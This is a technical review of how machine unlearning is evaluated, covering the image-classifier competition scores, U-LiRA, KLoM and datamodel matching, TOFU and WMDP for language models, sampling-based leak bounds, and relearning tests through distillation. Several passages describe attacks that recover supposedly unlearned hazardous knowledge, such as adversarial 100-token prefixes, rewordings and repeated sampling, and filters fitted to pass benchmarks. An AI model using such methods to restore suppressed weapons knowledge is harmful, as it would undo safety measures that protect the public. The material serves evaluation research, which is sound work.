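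The competition attracted 1,121 teams and used CASIA-SURF, a dataset of face photographs. Teams submitted code without seeing the photographs, the models or the details of the attacks, and each method had eight hours to produce 512 unlearned models. To save computing time, the organisers started all 512 runs from the same original model. They then compared the results with 512 retrained models. Their later study used 1,024 models of each kind, with a separate original for each unlearned model, and repeated the whole procedure up to 20 times to obtain confidence intervals. Fabian Pedregosa, one of the organisers, reported in a talk that 40% of entries beat the baseline, which fine-tuned the original model on the retain set for one epoch.

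### What the competition found

The method with the best forgetting score, by Sebastian Oleszko, prunes the network by resetting the 99% of weights with the smallest magnitudes. It then fine-tunes the network on the retain set, with an extra loss term that keeps the predictions about as uncertain as the original model's. The method also lost the most points for reduced accuracy. Most of the other leading entries also damaged the original model and then repaired it. Some reset whole layers, and others added noise to the weights.

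The accuracy gap was a poor proxy for the forgetting score. Fine-tuning did badly on both measures, but several methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores. The leading methods also ranked differently under a simple membership inference attack, although its confidence intervals were too wide for Triantafillou and colleagues to draw a firm conclusion.

Results varied widely between faces. Some had values of ε near the maximum for all twelve methods, while others were easy for every method to forget. The hardest faces differed between the two methods with the highest forgetting scores. A good average score therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will work well for a particular person who asks for deletion.

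These findings come from a narrow test, in which the forget set contained people from only two of the ten age groups, nearly all of them from one. The entrants had also tuned their methods to raise this score, although Triantafillou and colleagues tuned the older methods on it too, to make the comparison fairer. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, only some of the leading entries still beat the older methods after light tuning. A small search found no settings that worked well for the winning method. In slides that Pedregosa included in his talk, Seif Eddine Achour, one of the leading entrants, argued that a retrained model is not always ideal and that similarity to one does not represent unlearning performance very well.

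### Cost, and thresholds fitted to the same models

The most thorough version of the test is extremely expensive. With 1,024 models and 20 repetitions, it requires 20,480 original models and as many retrained ones. Triantafillou and colleagues looked for cheaper versions that would give the same ranking:

| Version | Original models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Resampling from a fixed pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
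| Same models in every repetition | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| One original for all unlearning runs | 1 | 1,024 |

The first three versions gave similar scores and rankings. The last, which the competition used, underestimated the winning method. That method adds no noise of its own, so its results from a single original probably covered too little of the range of retrained models. Lanyon and colleagues describe this problem. In the extreme case, a deterministic method would return the same network 512 times, and a narrow band around that network's output would separate it from almost all retrained models, even if the method worked perfectly across originals.

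Even the version that needs the least compute retrains the model over a thousand times to check a method meant to avoid retraining it once. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that running a separate evaluation for every deletion request would defeat the purpose. Using this much compute makes sense only if one evaluation can show that a method works on many later forget sets, and the mixed results on handwriting are a reason to doubt that it can.

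Another objection is that the test chooses its threshold and measures its error rates on the same models. When many thresholds are tried, some will separate the two samples partly by chance, which makes ε too large and the unlearning method look worse than it is. Triantafillou and colleagues checked this by choosing thresholds on 1,024 models of each kind and measuring error rates on another 1,024, after smoothing the second sample to avoid error rates of exactly zero. As expected, forgetting scores rose, but only moderately, and the ranking of methods stayed the same. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how much privacy a method provides.

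### U-LiRA

Jamie Hayes and others introduced U-LiRA in 2024 by adapting LiRA, a strong membership inference attack, to unlearning. Earlier attacks on unlearned models usually used one classifier for all examples, trained, for instance, to distinguish the model's losses on forgotten images from its losses on test images. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, Hayes and others showed that such attacks had overestimated the privacy that unlearning provides.

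U-LiRA builds a separate attack for each example. As Georgiev and colleagues describe it, the attacker first trains many *shadow models*, which imitate the model under attack. Some of them train on the example and then unlearn it, and the others never train on it. The attacker records each shadow model's rescaled confidence on the example and fits one Gaussian to each group. Write N_u for the density of the first Gaussian, N_r for that of the second, and o for the output of the model under attack. The attacker guesses that this model unlearned the example if

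N_u(o) / (N_u(o) + N_r(o)) ≥ 1/2

Suppose the unlearned group has a mean of 4, the other group has a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The two densities are equal at 3, so the attacker guesses "unlearned" for any output of 3 or more and is right about 84% of the time. If the two Gaussians were the same, the attacker could do no better than 50%.

Hayes and others reused shadow models across examples, because training new ones for every example would take too much compute. They trained 256 models on random halves of the data and had each one unlearn 40 random forget sets separately, which gives 10,240 unlearned models. Some of these serve as shadow models and the rest as targets. For each target, the attacker has to distinguish the examples that the model unlearned from an equal number that it was never trained on.

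A useless model can pass this test. If an unlearning method returns a classifier that answers at random, its outputs have the same distribution on forgotten and unseen examples, so the attacker guesses "unlearned" with the same probability q for both. The attacker is then right on a share q of the forgotten examples and 1 − q of the unseen ones, which averages to exactly 50%. Georgiev and colleagues brought the attacker's accuracy close to 50% by raising the learning rate of gradient ascent until the model lost about 20 points of validation accuracy. A U-LiRA result should therefore be reported with the model's accuracy. Vahedifar and colleagues similarly warn that chance-level accuracy in membership attacks generally does not by itself prove successful unlearning.

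### KLoM

Georgiev and colleagues designed *KLoM*, the KL divergence of margins, to compare unlearned models directly with retrained ones. The margin is a single number that measures how strongly a model favours the correct class over the others. For one example, they collect the margins of 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models, sort each set into 20 bins, and compute

KLoM = Σ r_b ln(r_b / u_b)

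where r_b and u_b are the shares of retrained and unlearned models in bin b. A bin that is empty for only one of the two groups gets a share of 0.00001 for that group, to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the score to about 12.

The random classifier does badly on KLoM because its margins don't follow the distribution of the retrained models' margins. A classifier that returns the same margin for every input does even worse. If half of the retrained models' margins fall in one bin and half in another, and the constant margin is in neither, the score is 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.00001) ≈ 10.8, close to the maximum.

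KLoM also requires only about 100 unlearning runs, compared with roughly 2,000 in the version of U-LiRA that Georgiev and colleagues ran, and it does not assume that the outputs are Gaussian. But the score depends on the choice of bins and on the small value used to fill empty bins. With 100 models, a single retrained model in a bin that contains no unlearned models adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.00001) ≈ 0.07. Two groups of retrained models would therefore rarely score exactly zero against each other.

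Smaller samples make this noise worse. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) reduces the comparison to 10 models and 10 bins, but still uses 10 original models, 30 retrained models for each forget set and 120 unlearned models. If it fills empty bins with the same value, 0.00001, a single retrained model in a bin with no unlearned models adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.00001) ≈ 0.92 to an example's score. Averaging over many examples reduces the random error, but not the upward bias.

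Georgiev and colleagues measured KLoM on forgotten, retained and unseen images. They used nine forget sets from CIFAR-10 and three from a subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Some forget sets were random, while others were groups of similar images, such as dogs facing the same way. They reported the 95th percentile of the scores as well as averages, to show how methods did on difficult images. Overall, the original model often matched the retrained models better than the model produced by an existing unlearning method did.

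This happened because the original model already behaves much like a retrained model on images outside the forget set, and unlearning often damages that behaviour. For one forget set of 500 images, the gradient ascent setting that best matched the retrained models on the forgotten images left the network with 10.9% accuracy, about the same as guessing among ten classes. For two other forget sets, SCRUB's accuracy fell to about 82%, compared with about 88% for retraining. Fine-tuning on the retain set did little damage but left the predictions on the forgotten images almost unchanged.

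*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) also compares 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones, using the forget sets of Georgiev and colleagues. It concludes that gradient ascent on individual examples is unsuitable for reliable unlearning, because raising the error on those examples is a different goal from matching a retrained model.

### Unlearning by fitting predicted outputs

Gradient ascent overshoots because it has no target. Georgiev and colleagues first tested the effect of adding one. They retrained models, recorded the models' scores for each class, and fine-tuned the original model to reproduce those scores on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. This fine-tuning, called *oracle matching*, took less than 5% of the computation of retraining. Partial retraining needed more than 60% of the computation of a full training run to match the retrained models equally well on the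 forget set.

Oracle matching isn't a practical unlearning method, because anyone who has a retrained model's outputs has already retrained. *Datamodel matching* replaces the real outputs with predicted ones. A datamodel for an image x is a linear formula that predicts the output on x from the list of training examples:

f̂_x(S′) = β₀ + Σ β_i(x), summed over the examples i in S′

S′ is any subset of the training data, and β_i(x) is the estimated effect of including example i. To estimate these effects, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 networks on random halves of the training set and fitted a sparse linear regression, which sets most of the effects to zero. The target for unlearning is the original model's output minus the sum of β_i(x) over the forget set.

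Suppose the original face classifier gives a forgotten photograph a score of 6.0 for the correct age group. If the datamodel attributes 2.5 of this to the photograph itself and 1.1 to other forgotten photographs of the same person, the target is 6.0 − 2.5 − 1.1 = 2.4. Fine-tuning stops lowering the score once it reaches 2.4. If a photograph's score does not depend on the forget set, its target is its original score.

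Georgiev and colleagues also tried a version that ignored the contributions from other photographs and used only each example's effect on itself. It worked equally well on random forget sets, whose members are mostly unrelated, but failed on groups of similar images. The failure is more relevant to deletion requests because a person's photographs are such a group.

Datamodel matching came close to full retraining on KLoM and beat all the earlier methods. It did less well on some retained and unseen images, probably because the fine-tuning undid some of the original model's overfitting. The comparison of computation leaves out training the 20,000 networks, which Georgiev and colleagues treat as a one-time step shared among many deletion requests. They found that 1,000 networks were enough for effective unlearning. TRAK, which estimates the effects with much less computation, gave worse results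 but still beat earlier methods. All these experiments used classifiers with few classes, and predicting every output of a language model in this way would take much more computation.

Datamodel matching has an advantage on this test because it fits the same kind of output that KLoM measures. Its good scores on unseen images are more convincing because the fine-tuning never used those images, but they are still evidence only about outputs.

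In one setting, matching outputs is enough to recover the weights. Georgiev and colleagues studied ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, with 100 training examples and 400 weights. With so few examples, infinitely many sets of weights give the retrained model's outputs on the training data. But the original and the retrained weights are both combinations of the training examples, so the difference between them lies in a 100-dimensional subspace in which the outputs determine the weights. Gradient descent on the outputs never leaves that subspace and therefore converges to the retrained weights:

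θ_t − θ_r = (I − 2ηXᵀX)ᵗ (θ_o − θ_r)

Here θ_o is the original weights, θ_r the retrained weights, θ_t the weights after t steps, X the matrix of all the training examples, and η a sufficiently small learning rate. Matching outputs on the retain set alone made almost no progress, because less than 0.01% of the required change lay in directions that the retained examples cover. Deep networks have no fixed subspace of this kind, so there is no comparable guarantee that their weights will match.

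### What a different attacker would find

The competition and KLoM both reduce a prediction to one number per model and example, which leaves out how the model divides the rest of its probability among the wrong answers. Suppose two face classifiers both give the correct age group a probability of 0.6. One gives the remaining 0.4 to a neighbouring group, while the other divides it equally among the nine other groups. The competition would record the same number for both. An attacker could easily tell them apart by their entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability and would be 0.67 for the first and 1.55 for the second.

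Lee and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They attacked unlearned models using the loss, the entropy or the confidence in the correct class, and compared each attack's success rate with its rate on a retrained model. The table shows the differences in percentage points for a random tenth of CIFAR-10, where zero is ideal.

| Method | How it unlearns | Loss | Entropy | Confidence |
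|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | Imitates an untrained network on the forget set | 10.0 | 2.5 | 19.3 |
| SCRUB+R | Raises the error on the forget set | 6.4 | 7.4 | 17.8 |
| SalUn | Trains selected weights on random labels | 0.3 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| WIG | Resets selected weights, then fine-tunes | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

SalUn does almost perfectly against an attack that uses the loss, but not against one that uses entropy. Lee and colleagues argue that methods which act directly on the forget set's predictions correct one property but not others, and that a real attacker would use the most revealing one. Their own method, WIG, avoids this because it uses the forget set only to choose which weights to reset. Lee and colleagues chose each method's settings to minimise an average that includes these three differences, so the comparison favours methods that do moderately well on all three.

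The U-LiRA attack was 82% accurate against SalUn, which did worse than simple fine-tuning (75%), and 60% accurate against WIG. Bad Teacher scored zero on the competition's scoring system, which means the attack perfectly separated its models from retrained ones.

The forget set can also still influence predictions on other images after unlearning. Lee and colleagues checked for this with a test by Goel and colleagues, which swaps some labels between two classes before training and then uses the unlearning method to remove the influence of the mislabelled images. A retrained network confused the two classes on about 31 test images, compared with 297 after fine-tuning and 46 after SalUn. The competition's forgetting score would not detect these errors because it uses only the forgotten examples.

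Unlike these attackers, the one in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* has the original model. It also receives the forget set and, in random order, one unlearned and one retrained model, and has to tell which is which. One successful strategy measures the KL divergence between each candidate's predictions and the original model's on slightly noisy copies of the forgotten images. The unlearned model is usually closer to the original. Another strategy uses a membership inference score. Unlearning methods designed to lower that score often pushed it below the retrained model's, which let the attacker identify the unlearned model.

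Attackers were right more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, across four unlearning methods and with 128 trials for each setting. They were always right when the forget set was a whole class. They needed no shadow models, so the result does not depend on thousands of training runs.

This game is a stricter standard than (ε, δ)-unlearning as Triantafillou and colleagues define it, because their definition averages over all the original models that training could have produced. A deterministic method could in principle satisfy that definition perfectly, but an attacker could still win the game almost every time by running the method on the original model and checking which candidate has the same outputs.

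## Output tests for language models that cannot be retrained

Large language models usually have no retrained version to compare with. Retraining is expensive, and outsiders often cannot get the training data, as Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that evaluations rely on proxy measures instead. Some researchers first train the model further on the material to be forgotten, in a run short enough to repeat without that material. Others use no reference model and test how much knowledge remains in the unlearned model.

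### TOFU and the truth ratio

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, from question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. They used GPT-4 to generate the authors and 20 pairs about each, then fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 40, 200 or 400 pairs.

Pretraining data cannot contain facts about these authors, so researchers can produce a model not trained on the forgotten authors by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on only the remaining ones. This *retain-only reference* takes the place of the retrained model.

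To compare the unlearned model with the reference, Maini and colleagues compute a *truth ratio* for each forgotten question q:

R = (average of P(â | q)^(1/|â|) over five wrong answers â) / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

Here ã is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and |ã| is its length in tokens. The exponents turn the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. One question is about the main genre of an author called Carmen Montenegro. The correct answer is historical fiction, and a wrong answer has romance in a similar sentence. Suppose the original model assigns an average per-token probability of 0.60 to the paraphrase and 0.30 to the wrong answers, which makes its truth ratio 0.5. A reference model trained without any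 data about Montenegro might assign 0.45 and 0.36, a ratio of 0.8.

*Forget quality* is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on these ratios. The test finds the largest gap D between the two models' cumulative distributions, meaning the largest difference, over all values x, between the shares of questions on which each model's truth ratio is at most x. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. With n questions, it is roughly

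p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²)

A low p-value is evidence that the models differ, but a high one means only that the test found no difference, which is more likely with few questions. A gap of 0.25 gives p ≈ 0.16 with 40 questions, which would pass at the usual threshold of 0.05, but p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹ with 400. Maini and colleagues tested the original Llama model, which had unlearned nothing, and got a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹ on the largest forget set and 0.0005 on the smallest. Forget quality therefore can't be compared between forget sets of different sizes.

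The test also pools the questions, so D would be zero even if an unlearned model had the same set of ratios as the reference but on different questions. Maini and colleagues considered comparing each example separately, as the NeurIPS competition did, but decided this would take too much compute for language models.

A model can also fail the test even if it was never trained on the forgotten authors. Maini and colleagues tested the pretrained Llama model before it had any training on TOFU. Its p-value was 0.003 against the reference for the largest forget set and 0.03 against the one for the middle set. Presumably the references had learned what TOFU answers usually look like, and the pretrained model had not. By contrast, references trained on different retain sets had p-values of 0.77 to 0.99 against one another.

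None of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tested achieved a forget quality above 0.05 on the smallest forget set. Some did on the larger sets, but the models they produced were unusable. One answered a question about an author's career by repeating the word "running". Maini and colleagues warn that such a model can get a good forget quality because it gives right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities. They therefore report a second score, *model utility*, which combines performance on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. Later methods did better, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reached a forget quality of 0.99 on the smallest set.

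TOFU's main limitation is that its facts are added to the model in a few passes at the end of training. This shortcut makes the test practical, but a method that removes those facts may not remove facts learned during pretraining.

### Multiple-choice tests with no reference

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity whose answers could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Unlearning here aims to remove a capability, whichever documents it came from, so there is no agreed retain set on which to train a reference model. The unlearned model's score is instead compared with chance, which is about 25% because each question has four options.

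RMU, a method that pushes a model's internal activations on hazardous text towards random targets, comes close to that. Thaker and colleagues report that it lowered the model's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and its accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge by only one percentage point.

But chance accuracy, which is 25% on WMDP, is a doubtful stand-in for the score of a model that never read the hazardous material. Such a model could still rule out some options using ordinary biology. Nobody knows how many WMDP questions it would get right, but where researchers have trained a reference model, it has often scored far above chance. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) found that models fine-tuned without a set of questions about images still answered 77% to 85% of them correctly. Those questions were easier than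 WMDP's, so the same figures can't be assumed for WMDP, but the right target there may also be well above 25%.

A score near chance can also come from damage to the model. Thaker and colleagues took questions from the general-knowledge test, which RMU is supposed to leave alone, and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the unlearning data. The original model's accuracy generally rose, while the RMU model's fell by 28 points. RMU had apparently trained the model to fail whenever certain words appeared, and a WMDP score cannot distinguish this from lost knowledge.

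The score also depends on how the evaluator reads the answer. The evaluator can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, or let the model write an answer and check the text. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) did both in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, after an attack that searches for a string of 100 tokens that brings back the unlearned answer when placed before a question. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 53.9% by letter and 26.3% by written answer. The first figure suggests that unlearning failed, but the second suggests that the attack recovered little that a user could read.

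Feng and colleagues also doubt that such attacks only reveal knowledge already in the model. They calculate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, and that about 1,430 bits could encode the answers to 55% of the biology questions. To test this, they optimised a string on a copy of a small Llama model that they had overfitted to the questions, then gave the same string to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have encoded answers, as they argue, but it may also have helped the ordinary model use knowledge it already had. They optimised the string on only seven questions, so it is hard to see how it could encode hundreds of answers.

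Their other experiment is a stronger argument for using a reference. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about TOFU authors, and its accuracy improved on questions it had not seen. The invented biographies evidently share patterns that help a model guess. A retain-only reference learns those patterns too, so comparing an unlearned model with it, rather than with chance, avoids counting them as leaked knowledge.

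### Other wordings and other languages

An output test covers only the prompts in it. In *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025), Wang, Jing and colleagues tested 13 unlearning methods on questions related to the unlearned ones. For example, if a model has unlearned who Prince Charles's son is, they also reword the question, use Charles's full name, ask who Prince William's father is, and ask for the birthday of Charles's son. They found that existing methods consistently failed to generalise to such questions, and that models could still recall paraphrased answers. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language does not necessarily transfer to others.

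Thaker and colleagues made an even smaller change, joining two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. The reference model, trained only on the retained data, invented an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained to say that it doesn't know refused both. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about the forget set, did not flag the prompt and answered both correctly. Both methods had done well on the retained questions when asked alone. The pairing hardly affected gradient ascent, which is usually the weaker method.

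Because the prompts are public, researchers can also fit a method to them. Without changing the model's weights, Thaker and colleagues added a filter that searches each question and answer for the full name of a forgotten author and returns a fixed refusal if it finds one. It blocked every question in the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% of those in the largest, and it left all the retained answers intact. For WMDP, they found that ECO's classifier relied on the word "college", which the testing software included in an introductory phrase before many of the harmless questions and none of the hazardous ones. Without that phrase, the classifier's accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing.

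### Answers that come up rarely

Most tests use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so its answer never changes. Chatbots usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. If a fact the model was meant to forget appears in 1% of its sampled answers, the greedy answer will probably not contain it, but someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it.

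Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sample many answers to each question and count how many leak the fact the model was meant to forget. They use the count to compute an upper bound on the leak probability that holds with a chosen confidence. If none of n answers contains a leak, the bound is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. At α = 0.01, this is about 4.5% for 100 answers and 0.45% for 1,024.

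They applied this to a Llama-2 model from which other researchers had tried to remove all knowledge of the Harry Potter books. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten the books, but for 38% of the questions the bound on the leak probability was above 10%. The true probabilities may be lower than the bound. They also sampled 1,024 answers from each model for one TOFU question, and the spread of the scores differed greatly between methods with identical greedy scores. For gradient ascent, the average score of the sampled answers matched the greedy score, so greedy decoding reflected the typical answer but not the variation around it.

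These counts have no reference either. An answer counts as a leak if it contains the right keyword, and a model that had never read the books would sometimes produce the keyword by luck. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that an unlearned model still mentioned English when asked which language a TOFU author writes in, although the probability of the correct answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06. The paper treats this as knowledge that the metrics missed. It may be, but a model with no information about the author would also be likely to guess English.

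### Which metrics detect knowledge

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how well metrics detect whether a model has knowledge it was meant to forget. They trained 30 models on data that included the facts in TOFU's largest forget set, in forms such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and 30 models on similar data without those facts. A metric's *faithfulness* is the probability that it gives a higher knowledge score to a randomly chosen model from the first group than to one from the second, so a perfect metric scores 1 and chance is 0.5. ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer, scored only 0.79. An answer that repeats the question's phrasing can earn a high ROUGE score even if it gets the fact wrong.

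Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) repeated the test with 20 metrics in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. The table gives some of their results for metrics that use only outputs. Robustness measures whether a metric's result still holds after someone compresses the model or trains it again on the forget set.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.379 |
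| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.907 | 0.675 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.859 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.816 | 0.757 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.333 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.707 | 0.875 |

Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest. The truth ratio was the most faithful of the output metrics, which supports its use in TOFU, but it was among the least robust. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar test on a model that handles images and text. BLEU, another measure of overlapping words, scored best overall in that test and ROUGE came second, so the ranking of metrics doesn't hold from one kind of model to another.

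Faithfulness is also an easier test for a metric than real use. The 60 models had either trained on the facts or not, and none had been trained to suppress them. An unlearning method trains a model to stop giving the forgotten answers. A metric that separates the two groups well can therefore still confuse a model that retains a fact but no longer outputs it with one that never learned it.

### Checking the experiment before the score

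Khan and colleagues argue that many unlearning scores mean little because something went wrong before unlearning began. They require an experiment to pass three checks:

- The original model must answer at least 15 percentage points more of the forget set correctly than the retain-only reference does. Accuracy on the retain set must be nearly equal, and no question may appear in both sets.
- The scoring rule must tell right answers from wrong ones.
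- The training code must do what the researchers intended.

Each check found a real problem. MMBench, a popular set of questions about images, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split puts copies of about half the questions to be forgotten in the retain set. A model that was not shown the answer options scored 87% under one lenient rule when the correct letter counted as the answer, and 84% when a wrong letter did. Two plausible coding errors wiped out the memorisation that unlearning was supposed to undo, and both training runs finished without an error message.

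They then tested 234 unlearned models that had passed the checks. Many papers treat lower accuracy on the forget set as better. This was broadly right for models that still worked on the retain set, since most of them had higher forget-set accuracy than the reference. It was wrong when unlearning was too aggressive. At the highest learning rate, ranking six methods on MMBench by lowest forget-set accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how close they came to the reference's accuracy on both the forget and retain sets.

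Khan and colleagues write that the retain-only reference "is not a gold-standard oracle", because the retain set may contain information related to the forget set, the reference depends on one training recipe, and other models trained without the forget set would be equally valid. Their own reference was a single run with one seed. These are good reasons to train several references rather than to use none, since a researcher who aimed for chance performance on the test questions would have preferred the most damaged models.

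A reference also helps to interpret recovered answers. In one experiment, Khan and colleagues trained models on several orderings of each question's options, so that the models learned the content of the answer and not just its position. After unlearning, the researchers reordered the options in the science questions that each model got wrong. The unlearned models answered 25% of these correctly in every new order, compared with 6% for the reference, which had not been trained on the forgotten questions. On MMBench the figures were 9% and 7%, so the effect may depend on the data.

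### The case for testing outputs

The best argument for output tests is that they measure what can be obtained by users of a closed service, who send prompts and never see the weights. Thaker and colleagues accept that a filter can be a reasonable solution in this setting and may work better than changing the weights. They object to the TOFU filter because real requests would not always contain the person's full name. Feng and colleagues recommend testing a model the way people will use it, which for a chatbot means written answers more than the probabilities of answer letters. The bound of Scholten and colleagues is directly useful for such a service because it gives an upper limit on the probability that the next answer to a given prompt will leak.

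The bound holds only for the prompts tested, and Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that no such test can cover every possible input. Researchers also disagree about whether a model has unlearned data if it only stops outputting it. Maini and colleagues say that prompting a model to ignore someone's data, without changing the weights, gives that person no real privacy under the right to be forgotten. The defence also works only while the weights stay private, since anyone who obtains them can remove the filter and train the model further.

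## Tests that alter the weights of models with matching outputs

Further training can restore material that an unlearned model no longer outputs. To test for this, researchers change the weights of an unlearned model and a retrained model in the same way, usually by brief fine-tuning, and then compare their outputs. If the models gave the same answers before the change but different ones after it, their weights differed in a way that the earlier comparison of outputs did not reveal. Researchers don't need to align the two models first, because reordering a model's hidden units doesn't change how fast it learns.

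### Copying a model that never read Korean

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used such a test to check whether ideal outputs would be enough. Their language models were small enough to train from scratch. The original model has about 100 million weights and was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Korean is the forget set, so the retrained model, which has the same architecture, was trained only on the English.

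They then used *distillation*, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The retrained model was the teacher for two students. The *matched original* started from the original model's weights, and the *fresh student* started from random weights. Both trained on English and Korean text to reduce the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and their own, which fell almost to zero in both cases. Georgiev and colleagues tried this method, called oracle matching, on image classifiers. After training, the matched original predicted Korean as badly as a model that had never read any.

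Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the original model's training. They repeated the runs at ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and checked the loss on new Korean text every five steps. At each check, they used the lowest loss from any learning rate to measure how much a model could recover. A single learning rate would be a poor test, since a model might relearn slowly only because that rate didn't suit its weights.

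At every learning rate, the matched original relearned Korean much faster than the teacher it had copied. The fresh student relearned it at nearly the same speed as the teacher. For comparison, the original model's loss on Korean before unlearning was 3.47.

A second version of the experiment used arithmetic and a model with about 300 million weights. The original model trained for 1,000 steps on English text and on problems in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It solved 87.5% of new addition and subtraction problems and 86.8% of new multiplication and division problems. The retrained model had the same number of training steps, but with more English text in place of multiplication and division. As in the first version, when the models were given 500 steps of relearning after distillation, the matched original recovered multiplication and division quickly, while the fresh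 student and the teacher were slow.

### Whether small output differences could explain the result

The students' outputs matched the teacher's very closely but not perfectly, and KL divergence can miss remaining knowledge of Korean. It weights each token by the probability that the teacher gives it, and a teacher that was never trained on Korean usually gives the correct Korean token very little. Suppose the teacher gives that token 0.1%, the student gives it 1%, and they divide the remaining probability in the same proportions. The KL divergence is then only about 0.007, but the student's loss on the token is lower by ln 10, or about 2.3. The outputs of a student that seemed to match could therefore still reflect some knowledge of Korean. This would lower the student's Korean loss before relearning began, so comparing the starting losses would reveal a large amount of remaining knowledge.

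However, leftover differences aren't needed to explain the result. The four-weight network and its rescaled copy had exactly the same outputs, yet one training step changed the copy's output about thirty times as much as the original's.

The fresh student relearned Korean slowly, which rules out several explanations for the other student's faster relearning. The teacher's outputs might have contained hints about Korean, the Korean text used in distillation might have taught the student something, or distillation might make any network quick to learn, but each of these would have helped the fresh student too. The main remaining difference between the two students is their starting weights.

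Those weights might have helped for a more general reason, though. The matched original had trained for longer than the other two models, which might make a network quicker to learn any language. A useful control would be a student first trained on English and another language, such as Japanese, for as long as the original trained on English and Korean. If that student learned Korean slowly after the same distillation, the original's advantage would have to come from its earlier training on Korean. Either way, the experiment shows that a model can match the retrained model's outputs and still respond differently to further training.

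### Relearning speed as a score

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn relearning speed into a single number. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set and add up its excess error over K steps:

delay = Σ (error after t steps − lowest achievable error), summed over t = 0 to K

Suppose an unlearned and a retrained model both start with 50% error on the forget set, and the lowest achievable error is zero. Over the first three fine-tuning steps, the unlearned model's error falls to 10%, 0% and 0%, and the retrained model's to 40%, 30% and 20%. The delay is 0.6 for the unlearned model and 1.4 for the retrained one, although both would have scored the same on an accuracy test before fine-tuning.

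For convex losses and gradient descent, Tran and Woo prove that the delay is at most

(λ₁/λ_d) × (starting loss − lowest achievable loss)

where λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest curvatures of the forget-set loss at the unlearned model's weights. The starting loss depends only on the model's outputs, but the curvatures also depend on how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the bound is only a rough guide for them.

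Tran and Woo designed an unlearning method to make the delay as long as possible. A ruined network could also have a very long delay, so the retrained model's delay is a better target than the longest possible delay.

### UNDO, and what it costs

The fresh student relearned slowly because it had copied the teacher's behaviour without starting from the original model's weights. Lee and colleagues turned this into an unlearning method by replacing the ideal teacher, which is unavailable in practice, with an ordinary unlearned model. One of their teachers came from MaxEnt, which trains the original model to give every token equal probability on the forget set while continuing normal training on the retain set. This raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about the loss expected from guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to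 4.99.

The MaxEnt model relearned Korean quickly, but a randomly initialised student trained to copy its outputs relearned it far more slowly. Across the methods and tasks that Lee and colleagues tried, some of these students resisted relearning almost as well as the retrained model. The student's resistance depends on the teacher having forgotten the target material and kept its other abilities. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU (which pushes activations towards random targets) left a teacher that still solved 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget and only 62% of the others, and its student was less resistant.

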